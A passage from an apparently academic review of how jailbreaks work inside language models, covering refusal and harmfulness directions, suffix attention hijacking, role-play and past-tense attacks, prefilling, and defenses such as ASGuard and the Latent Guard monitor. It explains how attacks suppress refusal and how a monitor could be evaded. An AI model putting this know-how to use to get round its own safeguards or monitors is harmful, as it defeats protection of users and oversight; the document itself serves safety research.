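To see how a jailbreak affects activations along the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues tested one optimized suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful requests as written, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They then computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The similarity was high for the requests as written and with the random string, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The suffix also made the eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction contribute much less, and they attended to the suffix instead of the request.

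The random string is a useful control because it shows that extra text alone does not cause the drop. But the result comes from one suffix and one small model. It also doesn't establish what the model detected, since the direction might represent harm or refusal. The result seemed to conflict with Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues noted the disagreement but did not resolve it.

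### A shift that many attacks share

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extended the comparison to 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They took most of the jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues but left out the encodings and multi-turn attacks. Four of the seven models they tested are easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). The other three, all from the Llama family, are harder.

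For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues computed a jailbreak vector, the average activation on requests with the jailbreak minus the average on the same requests without it. They took both averages from a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. At the same token, they built a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions that ChatGPT had written using most of the same words. These requests matched more closely than those used by Arditi and colleagues, whose harmless requests came from an unrelated collection, so their two averages could also differ in topic or style.

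In the four easily jailbroken models, the vectors for different jailbreaks resembled one another, with mean cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. To check that vectors in these models are not all this similar, Ball and colleagues added two that should differ, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which had not worked as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. In every model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors also pointed away from the harmfulness vector. Ball and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks prevent refusal by suppressing the model's detection of harm.

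Ball and colleagues' own results show that a drop in harmfulness cannot fully explain how the jailbreaks work. When they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors stayed almost as similar to one another, so the attacks must share something else as well. The size of the drop also didn't predict which attacks worked best. In a 2024 version of the paper, a jailbreak that places the request among unrelated poems produced some of the largest drops, yet it worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play as an evil confidant worked on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small drop. They described this part of their evidence as correlational.

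Averaging may have hidden some of the variation. Suppose the harmfulness signal is 0.8 on plain requests, and that half of an attack's successful prompts lower it to 0.2 while the other half leave it at 0.8. The average is then 0.5, which looks like a moderate drop even though no single prompt produced one.

The strongest part of the study is an intervention in which Ball and colleagues took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token while the model ran. If the attacks had nothing in common, a vector from one type should have little effect on another. In the 2024 results, which cover the four easily jailbroken models, subtracting any one jailbreak vector left 0–14% of the jailbreaks working, averaged over the attack types, compared with 57–71% for a random vector of the same length. The vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes left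 none working in all three models where they tried it. They also added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. The models then gave harmful answers to 27–93% of the requests, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0–19% for a random vector. In the 2026 version, they report that subtracting the vectors also works on the Llama models, for the few attacks that had succeeded there.

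The vectors therefore influence the outcome, but it is less clear whether the attacks work by the same mechanism. Like LOCA's patches, the intervention moves the activations toward those of a refused request, so it need not reverse what the attack did. The random vector also stopped about a third of the jailbreaks, in some cases because the model produced a fragment or no longer addressed the question. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, reports a more extreme result: replacing the model's whole activation restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did replacing it with one from a harmless request. Any experiment that claims to have restored a refusal therefore needs a comparison with random or harmless activations.

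### Reading at an earlier token

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. So they looked for representations of harm and refusal at two tokens, comparing the last token of the user's text with the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers.

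Because harm and refusal usually go together, Zhao and colleagues needed exceptions. They collected harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak and harmless requests that it wrongly refused. They then asked whether the activation h for each exception was closer to the refused harmful requests or to the accepted harmless ones. One of their measures is a difference of cosine similarities:

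s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

For a harmful request that the model answered, s should be high if the activations at a token reflect harm, because the request belongs with the other harmful ones, and low if they reflect refusal, because the model did not refuse. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, the activations grouped by harm at the last token of the user's text and by refusal at the last token of the prompt. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused fitted the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighboring tokens, but only the last token of the user's text tracked harm correctly in all the models.

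The activations at the end of the prompt might still reflect harm if the model misclassified exactly those requests it handled wrongly. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they report, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, but adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse. This weakens a check in the earlier study. Ball and colleagues had validated their harmfulness vector by showing that it could induce refusals, but a direction that encoded only refusal would also have passed.

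Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model answered "No" to this question for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The model answered "Certainly" for a request about making a bomb, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed that to "No".

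This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. Adding the refusal direction to the question about the bomb also produced "No", which literally means that the request was harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain that the direction triggers words that express refusal. But if it promotes "No" whatever the question, we can infer little about the model's judgment from the unchanged answer about the cake. In a comment on a summary of the paper, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may produce refusals shallowly, by eliciting the tokens that models learn to use for refusing.

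Zhao and colleagues scored several categories of jailbreak at both tokens. The refusal score was low overall, as in the earlier work. The harmfulness score stayed high for some of the jailbreaks, so in these cases the model seems to have represented the request as harmful without refusing it.

The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement with Ball and colleagues. The token they call the last of the instruction is the template's end-of-instruction tag, which comes after the user's text and so lies in the region where Zhao and colleagues find refusal. Their "harmfulness" vector may therefore measure a mix of harmfulness and refusal. Ball and colleagues knew from Arditi and colleagues that this tag is tied to refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the tokens of the request. The conclusions were similar, but the drops were smaller in every model except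 MPT 7B, which is roughly what such a mix would produce.

The attacks themselves also differ. *HARC* (2026), a defense paper, compares three of them at the prompt and finds that one lowers refusal alone, one lowers harmfulness and one lowers both. This is the most direct evidence that each side may be right about different jailbreaks. On present evidence, some jailbreaks keep a model from recognizing harm and others only keep it from refusing. How many fall into each group is uncertain, partly because scores read at the last token of the user's text come from quite different kinds of text in different attacks. In a suffix attack that token is part of the gibberish, and in a role-play prompt it may belong to a repeated rule.

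### A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal

If a model's activations represent a request as harmful even when the model is about to answer it, a monitor could use them to catch the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard. It checks whether the activation at the end of the user's text lies closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one, and the system can cut off the reply if the harmful cluster is closer. The monitor needs no second language model, and the same check can identify harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

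Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify harmful text. They tested both on successful jailbreaks that used optimized suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, and on plain requests that the model had handled wrongly. Latent Guard did about as well or better overall. The largest gap they highlight is on persuasion, where Latent Guard classified 75% of prompts correctly using Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Persuasive prompts wrap a harmful request in a reasonable-sounding argument, so a classifier that reads only the text may well miss them.

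The signal also survived when Zhao and colleagues attacked models by fine-tuning them to accept harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, but their internal representation of harm remained largely unchanged. A developer who offers a model through an API could therefore keep using the monitor after a customer had fine-tuned the refusals away. It would be useless for a model whose weights are public, because anyone could run the model without the monitor.

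Latent Guard came directly from the analysis. Zhao and colleagues chose its token because of the clustering results, and the monitor works only if the harm signal remains when refusal fails. A jailbreak that lowers this signal should therefore get past it, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could design one. Defending against such a jailbreak would require improving the model's recognition of harm, whereas for the others it may be enough to make better use of what the model already represents.

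### One mechanism or several

Some defense papers assume that jailbreaks share a single mechanism. Yu and colleagues, who developed ReFAT, describe removing the refusal direction as a universal mechanism of attacks, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) calls its suppression the core mechanism that jailbreaks exploit. As evidence, the latter reports that activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction falls markedly under adversarial prompts. However, different attacks can cause this fall in different ways, and other researchers have questioned whether refusal has a single direction to suppress.

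Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal using gradients instead of averages. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found whole cones of them. A cone built from the vectors b₁, …, b_k contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k, with each λ at least zero

and for two vectors it is simply the wedge between them. If every direction in the wedge can control refusal, then subtracting averages finds one member of a large family, and the success of removing that member does not show that it is the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues also argue that telling two mechanisms apart requires attention to nonlinear effects as well as linear ones. This matters for Zhao and colleagues, because a cosine similarity of 0.1 cannot by itself establish that harm and refusal are separate. Their case has to rest on the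 steering experiments.

Different directions can still share one mechanism, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with the safety-related ones closer to one another than to the rest, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between more correct refusals and more mistaken ones. The paper attributes this to the component that the directions share, and finds that the features specific to each category mainly shape the style of the refusal.

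Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, took up the question from the side of the attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts in all, on five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. HarmBench's judge decided which attempts had worked. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict success from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The simplest probe was linear:

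ŷ = sigmoid(wᵀx + w₀)

It projects the activation x onto a single direction w and converts the result into a probability. Two others, a small neural network and a small transformer, could also detect nonlinear patterns.

On attack types in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for Gemma and Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Accuracy on the held-out attack often fell below chance, and the mean was typically under 70%. Ministral, which had the least safety training, was the exception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

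The probes could also have failed for the simpler reason that they learned to identify individual attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe can do well by identifying the attack and predicting from how often that attack works. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar attack even if every jailbreak acted on the model in the same way. Training each probe on the successes and failures of a single attack would remove this shortcut.

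The case for nonlinear features is also mixed. When Kirch and colleagues trained probes on one layer and tested them on others, the neural network probe beat the linear probe in every model, but by only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points on average. Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They shifted the activations in a middle layer to raise or lower a probe's prediction, and shifts guided by nonlinear probes had larger and more reliable effects. Shifts toward compliance nearly doubled the attack success rate, while shifts toward refusal protected the models about as well as supervised safety fine-tuning, without retraining or a loss of general ability. They ran these tests on 100 plain harmful requests, so the results show that the features influence compliance but do not establish that reversing the features would stop any particular jailbreak.

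Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Ball and colleagues found jailbreak vectors that transfer, which shows that shifting activations in one direction can undo many attacks. The probes Kirch and colleagues tested failed to transfer, which shows that the signs of success in one attack are a poor guide to success in another. Both results would hold if attacks first disturbed different parts of the computation but eventually weakened refusal in the same way. In that case, a defense that acts on refusal itself could protect against many attacks, while a detector trained on known attacks would need updating for new ones.

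### Harmful requests in verse

Poetry is a good test of these ideas because it changes a request's form while keeping its purpose. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts from a public safety benchmark into 1,200 poems. They gave both sets to Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked them. The attack success rate was 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for poetry.

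Sorokoletova and colleagues tested which features of a poem make it work as a jailbreak by removing poetic devices from poems and adding them to prose, using 30 pairs for each device. No single device mattered much. Removing the rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to prose prompts that the model had refused produced 7 unsafe answers, but in all seven, making the prompt rhyme had removed an explicit harmful term. Moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems did change the model's behavior consistently. They conclude that the poems work because odd style and indirect vocabulary accumulate, and together avoid the words that safety training has taught the model to react to.

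This fits mismatched generalization and suggests that the model may fail to recognize the harm. However, the study measured attention, not a harmfulness or refusal direction. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded how strongly the model attended to six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation, for the first 50 tokens of each answer. They split the answer into three phases and the layers into four groups, so each prompt had 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 attention values.

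A linear probe on these numbers distinguished poetry from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes trained to predict whether the answer would be harmful were much less accurate, reaching 67.3% on prose and 65.8% on poetry. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53% of the poems. More flexible classifiers did no better overall. The model's attention therefore differs clearly between poetry and prose, but that difference explains little about which poems succeed.

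This is not a mechanistic analysis by the definition used here, because the researchers changed only the text, not the model's internals. They suggest looking for a direction that represents poetic style and weakening it, but they tested no mitigation. They also suspect that the computation relevant to safety lies largely outside attention, in the MLPs and the residual stream. Their data cannot settle this, because they kept only the strongest attention from any of the model's 40 heads at each token and layer, and so could have missed a few heads that decide the outcome.

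## Switching attention heads off and on in suffix, role-play and rewording attacks

The poetry study left open whether any particular attention head affected the answer. Several groups have tested this for other attacks by ablating heads or replacing their outputs with those from another run. They mainly studied optimized suffixes, role-play and requests reworded into the past tense, and some used their findings to build defenses.

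### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

Arditi and colleagues had noticed that the heads behind refusal attended to the suffix instead of the request, but they had studied only one suffix. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether the attack depends on this. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for one request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes also worked on other requests, typically a few percent of them, but the strongest worked on 20–60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this share a suffix's universality.

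Ben-Tov and colleagues then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens at every layer. When the template tokens just before the answer could not attend to the suffix, nearly every attack failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other tokens, such as the first words of the answer, stopped only some attacks. To test whether the suffix works only by making the model open with a word like "Sure", they supplied an affirmative opening themselves and repeated the experiment. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

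In the reverse experiment, they paired a failed attack with a successful one for each of 300 requests, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked. The suffix therefore works largely through these few tokens, which the user did not write.

To measure that influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into the contributions of earlier tokens. With yᵢ for the contribution of token i, summed over heads, and y for the total, the dominance of a group of tokens T is

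D(T) = ⟨Σ over i in T of yᵢ, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and the suffix's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75.

In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including random words, style instructions and a handwritten jailbreak, while the contribution of the harmful request almost vanished. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. More universal suffixes hijacked more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer, and the relationship held even among attacks the model refused. Changing the search to reward hijacking produced more universal suffixes on all three models tested. The average share of requests a suffix jailbroke rose from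 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' mitigation weakens the same pathway, from the user's text to the template tokens. For every prompt, harmful or not, it takes the 1% of contributions along this pathway with the highest attention scores and multiplies them by 0.1. It works without training and without identifying where a suffix begins. They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the mitigation. With it, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma, 16.3% on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama. Scores on a test of general helpfulness fell by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most one point.

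These are good results for such a simple change. But the test used only GCG attacks, with suffixes optimized against the undefended model. Since handwritten jailbreaks showed much weaker hijacking, there is little reason to expect the mitigation to stop them.

### A circuit for saying "Sure"

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, a workshop paper, also studied optimized suffixes, but searched the whole model instead of starting from attention. A circuit, in this work, is a subset of the connections between components that can reproduce a behavior without the rest. Llama 2 7B Chat has about 1.6 million such connections, or edges, so removing each one in turn would take far too long. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of removing an edge from a gradient:

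change in loss ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation on the edge, e′ is its replacement (zero, in this case), and L measures how badly the model predicts the jailbroken answer. LOCA ranks its patches by a similar estimate. A second method, subnetwork probing, trains a mask over all the edges at once and penalizes it for keeping too many.

Only the second method gave a faithful circuit with less than 10% of the edges. Mehrbod and colleagues then removed a circuit with 5% of the edges, still about 80,000, while the model produced the first token of its answer, and let the intact model write the rest. The model refused 80% of 50 test prompts from a general set of harmful requests, and 48% of those from a narrower set about hacking and theft.

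The abstract describes this as a cut in attack success of "up to 80%", but the figure is a refusal rate, and putting a random token first already produced refusals on 30% of the general set. A fairer reading is a gain of 50 percentage points on the general set and 20 on the narrower one. The circuit may also have little to do with jailbreaks. Mehrbod and colleagues selected edges for predicting answers that open with "Sure, here is", and removing them stopped the model from writing "Sure". Models also use these words to answer harmless requests, but the researchers didn't test whether removing the edges affects those answers, or whether forbidding the word would have worked as well.

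Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not build a detector, so they have no false-alarm rate to judge. When they left the circuit out for the whole answer, the model wrote nonsense. The paper shows that researchers can run circuit discovery on a jailbroken 7-billion-parameter model, but it does not yet show that the circuit is specific enough to use.

### Where role-play interrupts refusal

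A role-play prompt leaves the harmful request in plain words, so it is easier to follow the harm signal through the model. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts and placed harmful requests inside them, along with harmless requests matched in topic and form. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but no more than about 10% with role-play.

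At each layer they took the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, once with plain requests, giving a contrast r, and once with role-play, giving δ. The score

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

gives the share of the plain contrast that survives. If r = (3, 4) and δ = (1.4, 0.2), then ρ = (4.2 + 0.8)/25 = 0.2.

Chowdhury and colleagues could compare successful and failed attacks in three models. In the later layers of these models, successful attacks left a score of 0.75–0.80 at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09–0.14 at the template tokens that open the model's turn. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at the template tokens was 0.26–0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a weakened "safety relay" between the representation of harm and refusal. The result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks. The score for the request was measured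 at its own tokens, wherever they stood in the prompt, rather than at the last token of the user's text.

But the high score at the request is partly due to the models' design. A token's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so instructions that follow the request can change the signal only after it. The comparison is also flawed because, in Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma, which accepts no system message, showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to explain all of it.

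Chowdhury and colleagues next divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. The parts depended on one another. On average across the models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. The persona added another 12.4.

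To find the components responsible in Llama, they ran the same request with and without one part of the prompt. They then copied the outputs of individual components from the run without that part into the run with it, and selected the components for which this most reduced compliance. They chose components on one set of requests and tested them on 258 others. For the scenario, three heads in layer 15 mattered most, and replacing their outputs cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). For the closing instructions, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 cut it by 33.3 points, and replacing those of three heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5. Random groups of heads in the same layers did not have comparable effects.

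The opposite swap had less effect. Inserting the outputs of the scenario heads into a run without the scenario raised compliance by 20.5 points, and the same swap with the closing-instruction heads raised it by only 1.2 points. These heads are therefore closer to being necessary for the attack than to being sufficient for it.

What the heads compute is still unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads separate carrying out an activity from analyzing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between prompts of the two kinds changed compliance, but so did swapping them between two wordings of the analysis prompt. They report that this failed to confirm the idea and that other tests found no sign of one component working through another.

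They offer no finished defense. Copying a head's output requires a version of the prompt without the role-play, an obstacle LOCA also faces. Adding an average correction to the activations does not require one, and it raised refusals in all four models when the prompt had no persona. But the correction for the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

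### Repairing a weakness to the past tense

Many models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will explain how people used to do it. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the attention heads behind this failure in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, and used them to build a defense.

Researchers reworded 100 harmful requests many times and separated those that the model answered when they were phrased in the past tense from those that it refused in both tenses. They traced a circuit for each group with a refined version of edge attribution patching. They then kept the attention heads that appeared only in the circuit for successful attacks, which left seven to eleven per model. Zeroing these heads' outputs lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 points, while zeroing random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2.

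The heads contribute to the attack, but most of its effect remains without them. In Llama, linear probes distinguished past from present tense with 77% accuracy using one head's activity and 73% using another's, compared with 50% for guessing. Park and colleagues infer that such heads detect the tense and lead the model to treat the request as a historical question, so that it recognizes the harm but does not refuse. The probes support the claim that the heads detect tense, but the rest of this account goes beyond the experiments, which did not measure a harmfulness direction.

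The defense, ASGuard, has two training steps. The first leaves the model's weights alone and learns a multiplier for each channel of each located head:

H′ = H ⊙ s

H is the head's output, s is the list of multipliers, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Training adjusts s until the model refuses the reworded requests. In the second step, Park and colleagues hold s fixed, fine-tune the whole model to refuse, and then remove s. They hope the model will learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

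Attack success fell from 42% to 8% on Llama, 51% to 8% on Qwen, 38% to 19% on Gemma and 28% to 9% on OLMo, with MMLU scores almost unchanged. But the refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful rose from 28.9% to 66.8% on Llama and from 12.9% to 70.5% on Qwen.

Park and colleagues ran better controls than the other groups, and the results for Llama show how much the located heads add:

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Past-tense attack success | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
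|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% |
| Scaling random heads | 25% | 43.3% |
| Scaling the located heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 5% of data on the attack | 21% | 50.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% of data on the attack | 3% | 80.3% |
| Representation rerouting | 0% | 84.8% |
| ASGuard on random heads | 5% | 89.0% |
| ASGuard on the located heads | 8% | 66.8% |

The full procedure stopped slightly more attacks with randomly chosen heads than with the located heads. But the model refused fewer of the harmless requests with the located heads, 66.8% instead of 89.0%. This benefit was measured against only one random selection of heads.

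ASGuard's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is harder to judge. A straight line between the two fine-tuned models' results gives an attack success rate of about 11% at ASGuard's level of over-refusal, compared with 8% for ASGuard itself. With only 100 underlying requests, this difference could easily be chance, and Park and colleagues did not try a mixture in between. They also drew their training and test prompts from the same 100 requests, which may overstate the performance of every method in the table that was trained on them.

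ASGuard's claim to the best balance between safety and usefulness depends on a combined score in which over-refusal counts for only a sixth. A fine-tuned version of Qwen that refused 98.5% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests scored 58.7, while ASGuard scored 58.8 on the same model.

ASGuard, unusually, was also tested on attacks it was not designed to stop. In the Llama model protected against past-tense rewording, the success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 15% to 1%, and that of requests rewritten in formal logic fell from 30% to 15%. Park and colleagues present this as generalization, but a model that had become much readier to refuse would also resist more attacks of every kind, and they did not run the same test on the fine-tuned models. When they located separate heads for each of the two new attacks and repeated the whole procedure, the success rates were 1% and 13%,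 almost the same as with the past-tense defense.

### Do different attacks use the same heads?

Several of these studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so their lists of heads can be compared. Park and colleagues list eleven heads for the past tense, four for optimized suffixes and two for formal logic. Only one head, in the first layer, is on more than one list. None of the seventeen entries matches any of the six heads that Chowdhury and colleagues found for role-play. Different methods may explain some of this disagreement, since Chowdhury and colleagues changed heads only at the template tokens while Park and colleagues traced whole prompts. But Park and colleagues used the same procedure for all three of their lists, and those barely overlap either.

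He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, approached the question from the other end. They first found the heads that normally push a model toward refusing or complying, and then checked what seven attacks did to them. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests and looked for the words that best matched each end of the probe's direction, such as "Sorry" and "Sure" in Llama 2 7B. A component's refusal score is the amount it adds to the first word minus the amount it adds to the second:

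score = F(x) · w(Sorry) − F(x) · w(Sure)

where F(x) is the component's output and w is the vector the model uses to score a word. One head in Llama 2 7B stood out for refusal and another for compliance. The table gives their activity under five of the attacks, on a scale where 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the compliance head's normal level on harmless ones.

| Prompt to Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Compliance head |
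|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stories nested within stories | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Role-play template evolved by search (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Template mutated by a language model (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen compliance components, but the effects they measured seem less uniform. GCG left the refusal head fully active and acted through the compliance head, while GPTFuzz did nearly the opposite. The GCG result also differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, whose suffix weakened the main refusal heads in Qwen 1.8B. Either the same attack acts differently in different models, or a single head is too narrow a measure.

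He and colleagues also report that the more an attack shifted these heads' activity, the more likely the probe was to classify the prompt as safe, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across five Llama and Vicuna models. Some correlation is expected, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words and then used those words to choose the heads. In one reply they tracked token by token, the model began by refusing while the refusal head was active, then gave a harmful answer as the head's activity faded. They never switched a head off or on, so their study describes what accompanies a jailbreak but doesn't test what causes it. They propose monitoring both the probe's output and the heads' activity, and training only the affected components, but they built neither defense.

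The heads seem to stay in place through further training. Vicuna 7B, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2, has its refusal and compliance heads in exactly the same places as Llama 2. Separately trained models may share only the general arrangement. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that interfering with a small set of heads was enough to break refusal in Llama 3 8B, while interfering with random heads was not. It also reports that Llama 2 had a similar number of these heads at similar depths. A defender could therefore expect to find a few influential heads in a new model, but would have to search for them again.

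### Comparing the fixes

The side effects reported for the suffix mitigation and ASGuard are not directly comparable because the two groups measured different things. The suffix mitigation lowered helpfulness by about two points, while ASGuard raised over-refusal by dozens of points. On MMLU alone, ASGuard's side effects would look just as small. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test the suffix mitigation on harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal is most likely to appear. Mehrbod and colleagues did not measure side effects.

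Both suffix fixes also lack a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. This matters because a developer who has collected enough attacks to locate the responsible heads could instead train the model to refuse those attacks. The mitigation by Ben-Tov and colleagues does have an advantage over fine-tuning, because anyone who runs the model can switch it on without changing the weights.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that removing carefully chosen heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly spared harmless requests, but halving or doubling the output of the same heads had weak and inconsistent effects. In the same experiments, wrapping a harmful request in other text drew attention to the wrapper whether or not the model complied. Attention hijacking may therefore explain optimized suffixes but not attacks written in ordinary language.

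Of these fixes, the one for suffixes draws most on an analysis of a jailbreak, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found the pathway first and then weakened it. For ASGuard, Park and colleagues used such an analysis to choose the heads, but they took the idea of scaling heads from work on retrieving information from long texts, and the idea of fine-tuning under a temporary intervention from research on controlling a model's character traits. Their control with random heads suggests that these borrowed steps account for most of the drop in attack success.

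## Why a model continues once a harmful answer has begun

Prefilling supplies the start of the model's own answer, unlike suffixes, role-play and rewording, which all work through the user's message. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for an ordinary purpose, getting replies in a fixed format such as JSON. According to Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, Anthropic removed the feature from its API as of Claude 4.6.

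Developers cannot prevent prefilling on a model whose weights are public. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefilling on 50 open-weight models and got harmful answers from all of them. They examined six large recent models more closely, counting an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed. For most of the six, at least one attempt worked on nearly every request. The lowest rate was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. This measure favors the attacker, who had 115 attempts per request, but for each of the other five models, the best single kind of prefilling still worked on at least 74% of requests. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

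The usual explanation, which underlies Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, is that a refusal is unlikely to follow a compliant opening. In ordinary text, writers finish their sentences, continue their lists and usually give the instructions they announce. A model trained to predict such text learns to keep to the grammar, format and stated intention of the text so far. This does not explain why safety training, which comes later, doesn't teach the model to stop.

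### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, first posted in June 2024, answer that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models from which the developers had made them. For 330 harmful requests, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers. They then gave each answer to both versions of a model, token by token, and measured how far the two versions' predictions differed:

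D(k) = KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer so far, and π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. D(k) was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. If safety training had taught the chat model to abandon a harmful answer at any point, D(k) would have stayed high throughout.

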